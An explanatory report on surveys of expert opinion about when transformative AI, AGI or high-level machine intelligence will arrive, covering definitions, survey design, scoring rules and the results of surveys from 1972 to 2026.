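# Surveys of expert opinion on transformative AI: why few are repeated and what forecasters use instead

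## What does a survey about transformative AI ask, and of whom?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Surveys of expert opinion ask informed people how likely it is that such AI, or something close to it, will arrive by a given date. Governments, funders and companies can use the answers to judge how long they have to prepare. For decades researchers ran most of these surveys only once. The main exceptions are the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, begun in 2016, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, begun in 2025.

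### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wanted to define the category by AI's effects on the world rather than its likeness to a human mind. Besides the rough comparison with the two revolutions, he gave a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do, without human help, all the work human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that then drives a transition of that size. It could perform, without human help and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example as advanced surveillance or autonomous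 weapons. Karnofsky conceded that even this definition leaves plenty of room for judgment.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it and picture too small a change, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much more modest. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change in them that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four other definitions and finds them all somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power.

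Most questionnaires therefore ask about a substitute for transformative AI, usually a machine with specified abilities. AI researchers can picture an ability more easily than a social upheaval, and it is easier to check later whether a machine has that ability. Three substitutes appear repeatedly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, but sources define the threshold differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list definitions that run from doing most economically valuable work at human level to matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional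 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A footnote to the same article describes a different test, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The panel's median expert gave 2050 as the date. In a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. That poll's definition required only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The two groups were therefore judging different thresholds, though this cannot explain the whole gap, because the poll was also small and had different respondents.

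High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has two definitions, and readers often mix them up. Müller and Bostrom coined the term for a 2012–2013 questionnaire, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided "human-level intelligence" because the phrase provoked resistance, and labels such as AGI because these would tie the survey to one camp. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what "most" meant.

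The Expert Survey on Progress in AI kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording as "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition replaces "most" with "every" and the typical person with human workers in general, and it adds the requirement that the machine be cheaper. A system could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition for years before it met this one, so the difference between the two surveys' forecast dates doesn't measure a change in opinion. In the rest of this report, HLMI has the stricter meaning unless the text names Müller and Bostrom.

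The same series includes a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers occupations, whereas HLMI covers tasks. Society reaches FAOL when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

A few questions are more directly about transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by social impact. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10. In spring 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the two levels closest to Karnofsky's definition of transformative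 AI. The question is about AI's impact rather than its abilities, but nobody can measure exactly whether AI has reached a given level.

### Capability, use and social change

A date for "advanced AI" can refer to any of three events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between them: a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. These events can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may not apply.

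HLMI and FAOL both belong to the first kind, and the instruction to respondents for each was to "think feasibility, not adoption." Even specialists get this wrong. Sarma and colleagues, in a text drafted largely by language models under human direction, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the wording rules out. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents made the same mistake.

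Researchers disagree about whether a capability date is a fair proxy for a date of social change. Karnofsky thought that HLMI would mostly be harder to reach than transformative AI, and that AI able to do most paid work would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. If so, an HLMI date is, if anything, too late. Economists tend to doubt the second claim. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to suppose "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' median forecast for American growth around 2050 was 3.5% a year under that assumption and 2.5% without it, a large difference, though growth has been that fast before. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would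 affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would come. The sample was small, with 69 economists. But if these economists are right, AI could have the abilities in Karnofsky's detailed definition well before society changed on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a capability date would be too early as a date for that change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote on the site AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the related argument that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

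### What a 50% date means

A careful answer to such a question is a probability distribution over dates, not a single year. Its curve starts near zero and rises over time, though not necessarily to 100%, since the event may never happen. Survey respondents give a few points on this curve. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities and asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, with a box for "never". Another method is to fix the years, say 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and ask for the probability that HLMI will exist by each. Grace and colleagues gave each format to half of their respondents and fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points.

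The 50% date is the year by which a person or group thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. News reports tend to misleadingly present it as the predicted year of arrival. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Someone with those beliefs would see a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and would not be astonished if it still didn't exist in 2070. A government worried about early arrival needs the 10% date more than the 50% date.

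The conditions attached to a question also affect the dates. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and Grace and colleagues did the same for HLMI, so their dates leave out wars and other catastrophes that might halt research. The 2050 date from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a different condition. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For a forecaster with exactly those answers, the unconditional probability is 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional 50% date falls between those years.

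### One-off surveys, repeated surveys and panels

If a second team follows up a one-off survey three years later with a similar question and gets an earlier date for transformative AI, the difference could come from news about AI, the new wording or the new respondents.

A periodic survey puts the same questions to the same kind of people at planned intervals, usually with a fresh sample each time. This removes differences in wording, but the people surveyed may still differ somewhat between rounds because the field has changed or the organisers have widened it. In 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, though Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on the answers.

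A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in their answers is a change of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among panelists who rated AI's impact on the Technological Richter Scale in both 2025 and 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Two separate samples could have shown the small rise in the average, but not how many people moved in each direction. However, panel members drop out, and those who stay may become less representative of their colleagues.

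### Whom the surveys count as experts

Surveys most often go to people who have published research papers, because publication lists supply names and addresses. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in leading AI venues in the previous year, and Müller and Bostrom included the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. These people know what current methods can do and where they fail, but Grace and colleagues add that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that influence progress. Publication is also a worse way to select experts than it used to be. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest wave of the series, the organisers think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in those venues.

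Recruiting experts through conferences is easier but more prone to bias. Two of Müller and Bostrom's four groups came from conferences that they had organised or hosted. One was a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose participants were often critical of large claims, and the other was a pair of meetings on AGI, whose participants were mostly committed to building it. The AGI participants gave a median 50% date of 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 to 2050. Response rates were 65% among the AGI participants and 49% among the philosophers, compared with 10% in the fourth group, a Greek professional association. According to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, a 2024 Pew Research Center survey defined experts as people in the United States who had written for or presented at an AI-related conference and whose work relates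 to AI. All such samples are open to Karnofsky's worry that people who take up these questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

Staff at AI companies can see unreleased systems and internal results. They also have a stake in the outcome and may share a culture. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how wide that divide is, but it is a reason to report the two groups separately.

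Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how they affected wages and output. This knowledge is relevant to how AI will be used and how it will change society, but it gives them no special insight into when a capability will exist. Karger and colleagues therefore recruited economists alongside company staff, policy researchers and members of the public. Recruitment was hard because the questionnaire took eight hours. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 finished it.

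Superforecasters are people chosen for their high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those in the study by Karger and colleagues had ranked in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Others had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes 60 superforecasters. They have practice in putting numbers on uncertain events, but they need not know anything about machine learning, and their record comes from questions that mostly resolved far sooner than one about 2050 will.

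### Calibration and the Brier score

The simplest measure of a forecaster's accuracy is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen, and likewise for every other percentage. Establishing this takes many resolved forecasts, and even then it doesn't show that the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 80 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 80% every time is perfectly calibrated.

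The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards forecasters for being calibrated and for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

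The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance. If she reports 80%, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. If she hedges and reports 60%, she expects 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36, which is again 0.20. In general, a person who believes q and reports p expects a score of

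q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so no other report does as well as the true belief. A rule with this property is called proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, the rule would not be proper. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly reporting 80% and only 0.20 for falsely reporting 100%, so she would do best to overstate her confidence.

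Expert surveys seldom apply such a rule to their respondents. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written rationales, which rewards effort and argument. They could hardly have paid for accuracy on a forecast about 2050, since it can't be scored until then, and one event can show very little about anyone's calibration. Testing these forecasters therefore requires questions with nearer dates.

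## Which surveys have been run, and which were repeated?

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys that had asked when HLMI or AGI would arrive, under varying definitions. The combined forecast fell after 2030 in all 19 surveys, and between 2035 and 2050 in most. Forecasts from 2016 on were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody before them had gone back to the same respondents, so the shift could have come from new people or new questions as easily as from a change of mind.

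### Early polls, 1972 to 2011

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest known poll in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reprint five points from his graph as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they may be head counts from the 67 people polled. Either way, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

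The next poll on Müller and Bostrom's list came 34 years later at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking 50 years since the meeting there that launched the field. Attendees, including all the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting, voted live on wireless handsets. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them years later.

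Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI in 2009. The respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (convincing judges in a written conversation that it is a person) by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at another specialist meeting, the Winter Intelligence Conference. The median date by which they gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, although many of the same people had been at the AGI conference.

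In 2006, most AI researchers surveyed at one meeting thought full machine intelligence would arrive after 2056 or never. Three years later, a smaller group at a conference on AGI expected something similar around 2040. The questions were not the same, but the estimates probably differed mainly because people who attend an AGI conference usually already believe AGI is feasible.

### Four groups, one questionnaire

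Müller and Bostrom thought earlier polls had questioned too few people from too narrow a circle. In 2012 and 2013 they sent one questionnaire to four groups and reported each group's answers separately. They modelled the wording on earlier polls, particularly Sandberg and Bostrom's, so that the results could be compared. The dates below are each group's median dates for the arrival of HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's looser sense. The last column gives the median probability that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI's arrival.

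| Group | Responses | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
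| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

All four groups put the 10% date between 2020 and 2024, so they barely disagreed about the chance of an early arrival. They disagreed more about the 90% date, and most about what would follow. They also differed on the route, with 46% of the AGI participants but none of the most-cited authors naming whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's workings into a computer, as one of the approaches likely to contribute most.

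The figure people usually quote from this survey is the pooled 50% date of 2040. It depends heavily on who happened to reply. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses, or 42%, and the pooled date is the same as theirs. A plain average of the four group medians would be 2047. (The 170 also include some double counting, because Müller and Bostrom counted a person who belonged to two groups in both.)

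The differences between the groups' 50% dates are less certain than the table suggests. The standard deviation within every group was more than a century, partly because the form accepted any year up to 5000, and two groups had fewer than 30 respondents. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the questionnaire might be worth repeating later, but no second round followed.

### Automating 90% or 99% of human tasks

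In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found a similar divide between conferences, and in their data it was statistically significant. They surveyed people at three conferences in the summer of 2018: two big research conferences, ICML (machine learning) and IJCAI (AI in general), and one on human-level AI. Every forecast differed by conference, and people at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty. Together with Müller and Bostrom's results, this makes it unlikely that the early dates from AGI circles are due to chance in one small sample.

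The three researchers also asked when AI systems would be able to automate a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, a question that doesn't compare a machine with a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by about 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by about 2068). Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as going from the 2018 level to 90%. If researchers picture progress this way, the same people will give a much later date when a definition requires "every task" than when it requires "most tasks".

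### Asking the same people again

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed two samples to look for changes of mind, which comparing groups at a single time can't show. For a new sample, they wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. About 20% replied, and 296 people gave usable forecasts. They also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their 2016 answers.

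The new sample's combined 50% date was 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 results by the same method and got 2058, so on this comparison opinion in the field had hardly changed in three years. But the group 50% date for the 49 people they re-contacted moved from 2062 to 2076.

That shift of 14 years was not statistically significant, but with only 49 people, the result is consistent with either no change of mind or a large one. The difference in question wording is a reason to take the shift a little more seriously than the test alone would justify. The re-contacted people got the strict 2016 definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The new sample got an easier one, under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier event should come sooner, yet the new sample's date was slightly later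 than the one from 2016. If Zhang and colleagues had kept the old wording for everyone, the new sample's date might well have moved noticeably later too, and the forecasts would no longer have looked stable. Nobody can check this, because the new sample was never asked the old question.

Over the same three years, forecasts for several concrete achievements moved the other way. In 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language models may explain this. Researchers apparently expected such models to achieve specific tasks sooner, but did not expect a machine that can do everything to arrive any earlier.

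When a survey goes back to the same people, some don't answer. Researchers with a first degree from an Asian university made up 29% of those who ignored the 2019 request and 14% of those who replied. In both 2016 and 2019, this group tended to give earlier dates. The re-contacted group's date of 2076 is therefore probably too late to represent everyone who answered in 2016, though the missing replies can't explain why the 49 who replied moved their dates later.

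### Surveys since 2024

Recent surveys of AI researchers are often much larger than Müller and Bostrom's, but many did not include a question about when transformative AI would arrive. Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, mainly about jobs, bias and regulation. Views differed by employer. Six in ten experts at colleges or universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

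*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues believe is the largest yet. They were mainly interested in attitudes, and one question asked respondents to write down what worried them most about AI. The team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of these answers did not lie in their predictive power. In what appears to be the same survey, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025), which adds that the question gave no timeline. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2200 could therefore both agree. Four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured pushing ahead.

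The Decoder reports that between summer 2024 and spring 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 participants alongside it. Fortune (2025) reports that more than three-quarters of the respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, and presents the result as support for skeptics of the AI companies' claims.

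The AAAI result doesn't imply that AGI is far away unless new approaches will be slow to arrive, and the Cybernews poll shows that many researchers don't assume this. Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. By Playtech's figures, 52.4% thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The poll also found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, a total of 66%. The two majorities must overlap, so at least 19 of the 103 people believed both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or was at most five years away.

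Each person in the Cybernews poll picked the period in which they expected AGI, which is different from giving the date by which they saw a 50% chance of it. Suppose all 103 had seen a 45% chance of AGI within two years and a 60% chance within five. Each could reasonably have ticked "three to five years", and the poll would have shown nobody expecting AGI within two years, although all of them thought it nearly as likely as not. If everyone who named no earlier period expected AGI later, the median answer is three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

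Some of the other answers suggest that respondents read the definitions loosely. Cybernews described artificial superintelligence as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% of respondents said that it already exists. The only question with a probability and a deadline was about harm. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

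The AI company Anthropic surveyed its staff and American adults on whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect it to. Anthropic polled 1,334 staff between 9 and 12 August, and the polling firm Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The 91% is a share of people, not a probability, so it would be the same whether each of those people thought the discovery 60% or 99% likely.

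Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group thought a current system could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, but only 38% of the public did. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. TecnoAndroid concludes that access to Anthropic's models can't fully explain the gap, because that access should also have affected opinions of today's systems.

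Anthropic staff often get to try models before release, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news item. Someone who has watched several generations of models improve from the inside may know more than the public about the speed of progress, even if both agree on what today's systems can do. Experience with the tools accounts for some of the difference between staff and the public. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected AI to handle at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of staff. But staff also work for a firm whose value depends on what AI will be able to do, and they talk mostly to each other. We can't tell from the survey how much their answers reflect knowledge and how much they reflect hope.

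Sacher and colleagues also asked about effects on the economy, which are closer to transformative AI than any single ability. Most staff expected American unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most workers outside the company expected 8% or less. The researchers used the answers to calculate the economic growth each group's expectations implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the public's figure is well above the 3.5% a year that economists in the study by Karger and colleagues forecast for around 2050, assuming rapid progress. Respondents were not asked about growth directly, and many might have balked at the number had they seen it.

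Morning Consult asked the Nobel question again in September, this time of 7,613 American adults, and the share who expected such a discovery rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise with samples this large, but one month is too short to tell a trend from a reaction to the news.

### The record from 1972 to 2026

The table below lists the main surveys in order. "Repeated" means that the organisers asked the same kind of people the same question again. Only two surveys of experts, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, are repeated by design. The four dates for the Expert Survey come from Portfolio.

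| Survey and year | People questioned | Respondents (response rate) | Event | 50% date | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Computer scientists in Britain and America | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 (middle answer) | No |
| AI@50 vote, 2006 | Conference attendees | 123 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 (middle answer) | No |
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2009 | AGI conference attendees | 21 | Turing test | 2040 | No |
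| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Conference attendees | 35 (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Four groups | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040 | No |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 352 in 2016; 2,052 in 2024 (10%) | HLMI | 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042 | Yes |
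| Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2018 | Attendees of three conferences | – | AI able to automate 90% or 99% of paid tasks | About 2043 and 2068 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new sample | ICML and NeurIPS authors | 524 (20%), 296 of them usable | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, re-contacted sample | Respondents from 2016 | 84 (24%), 49 of them matched | HLMI | 2076 (2062 in 2016) | One follow-up |
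| Pew Research Center, 2024 | AI experts in the United States | 1,013 | None; attitudes | None | No |
| AAAI, 2024–2025 | Participants in a survey beside an expert panel | 475 | AGI by scaling current approaches | None; agreement only | No |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, first reported in 2025 | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 | None; attitudes | None; agreement only | No |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 2025 | A standing panel of experts and superforecasters | – | AGI | 2050 for experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Yes |
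| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its own staff and American adults | 1,334 and 10,980 | Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | None; 91% and 39% expect it | One question, with the public only |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Authors of AI papers | 103 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 (middle answer) | No |

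## How does the longest-running survey work, and what has it found?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the only one of these surveys with enough rounds to show a trend. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. Over those eight years, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. How well this change reflects opinion in the field depends on whom AI Impacts invited and who responded.

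### From author lists to a forecast

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published the year before at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI, ICLR (another leading machine-learning conference), the AAAI's general AI conference and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). The list had about 21,800 names, and they found email addresses for 20,066. Because they wrote to everyone they could reach, they didn't have to judge who counts as an expert. They also didn't recruit by word of mouth, which would have favoured people who already cared about the subject.

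Authors received an advance notice, a personal invitation and then reminders. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics of the survey, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. An invitation that mentioned human extinction would probably have attracted people who worry about it and put off people who find the idea silly. Respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work. In 2022, 8–9% of recipients answered the first invitations, and several reminders raised the response rate to about 17%.

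The full questionnaire would take far longer than a quarter of an hour, so software assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, and each task received around 250 estimates. That year's HLMI date rests on 1,714 people's answers and the FAOL date on 774. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and the lowest figure for any such question was 90%, so some critics were wrong to conclude from the smaller numbers that many respondents had skipped questions.

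Random assignment also lets the team test whether wording matters, because similar groups answer different versions of a question. For example, some people estimate the probability of an event by a given year, while others estimate the year by which it reaches a given probability. Each person keeps the same format throughout to avoid confusion.

The team then removes unusable answers, such as those in which the probability falls over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. In 2023 they removed about 8% of the answers about dates because of this and similar errors. They turn each remaining set of answers into a curve and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

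AI Impacts has kept the questions almost unchanged, even where changes might have improved them. Respondents still estimate dates for tasks from the 2016 survey that some people would say AI can already do. In the first wave, the organisers mistakenly asked about HLMI 40 years ahead, although the other questions in that format used 50. They have kept the 40-year question in later waves so that the answers remain comparable.

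### The four waves

The figures for the first three waves come mainly from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio's account of the report that AI Impacts lists as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The number of invitations for 2022 is estimated from the response rate.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of the authors) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | Same six as in 2023 |
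| Dates of fieldwork | 2016 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Invitations | – | About 4,300 | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed |
| Response rate | Above 15% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| First results published | 2017 | 2022 | January 2024 | September 2026 |
| Journal article | 2018 | October 2025 | October 2025 | – |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2059 or 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
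| 50% date for FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey has two HLMI dates because AI Impacts' first report, quoted in *2022 ai expert survey results*, gave 2059 and the later journal article gave 2060.

The response rates for 2023 and 2024 are not quite comparable. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,607 of the 20,066 invitations failed to arrive, and the 15% rate for 2023 is a share of the remaining 18,459. The 10% rate for 2024 is a share of all the addresses. Measured as a share of all addresses in both years, participation fell from 14% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

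For 2024, AI Impacts also removed 472 respondents, nearly a quarter of the total, because it had invited them by mistake. Grace and colleagues describe excluding invalid answers from the 2023 survey, but not people invited by mistake. If the 2023 mailing list contained similar mistakes, that sample may have included people who didn't belong in it, and part of the five-year change in the HLMI date between the two waves could come from removing such people only in 2024.

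The 2024 results were also old when they came out. Respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the report 21 months later, by Portfolio's dating. The 2042 date therefore doesn't reflect how researchers have reacted to AI progress in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts was much quicker with the 2023 wave, publishing the first results within three months.

### What moved and what stayed the same

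The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37 or 38, mostly because time had passed. By the end of 2024 the wait was 18 years, 27 fewer than in 2016. Eight of those 27 years were elapsed time, and the other 19 came from a change in the forecast. Nearly all of that change came after the summer of 2022.

The expected date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. It has always been decades later than the HLMI date, and nobody has established why. The gap shrank from about 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024.

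In 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, but both waits shrank by just over a third. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Respondents in the later waves gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks compared. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier one for AI researchers. So since 2016, dates have moved earlier for HLMI, the most general of these questions, but not for most of the specific ones. If researchers had reached their HLMI dates by adding up the tasks that remain, the two sets of answers should have moved together.

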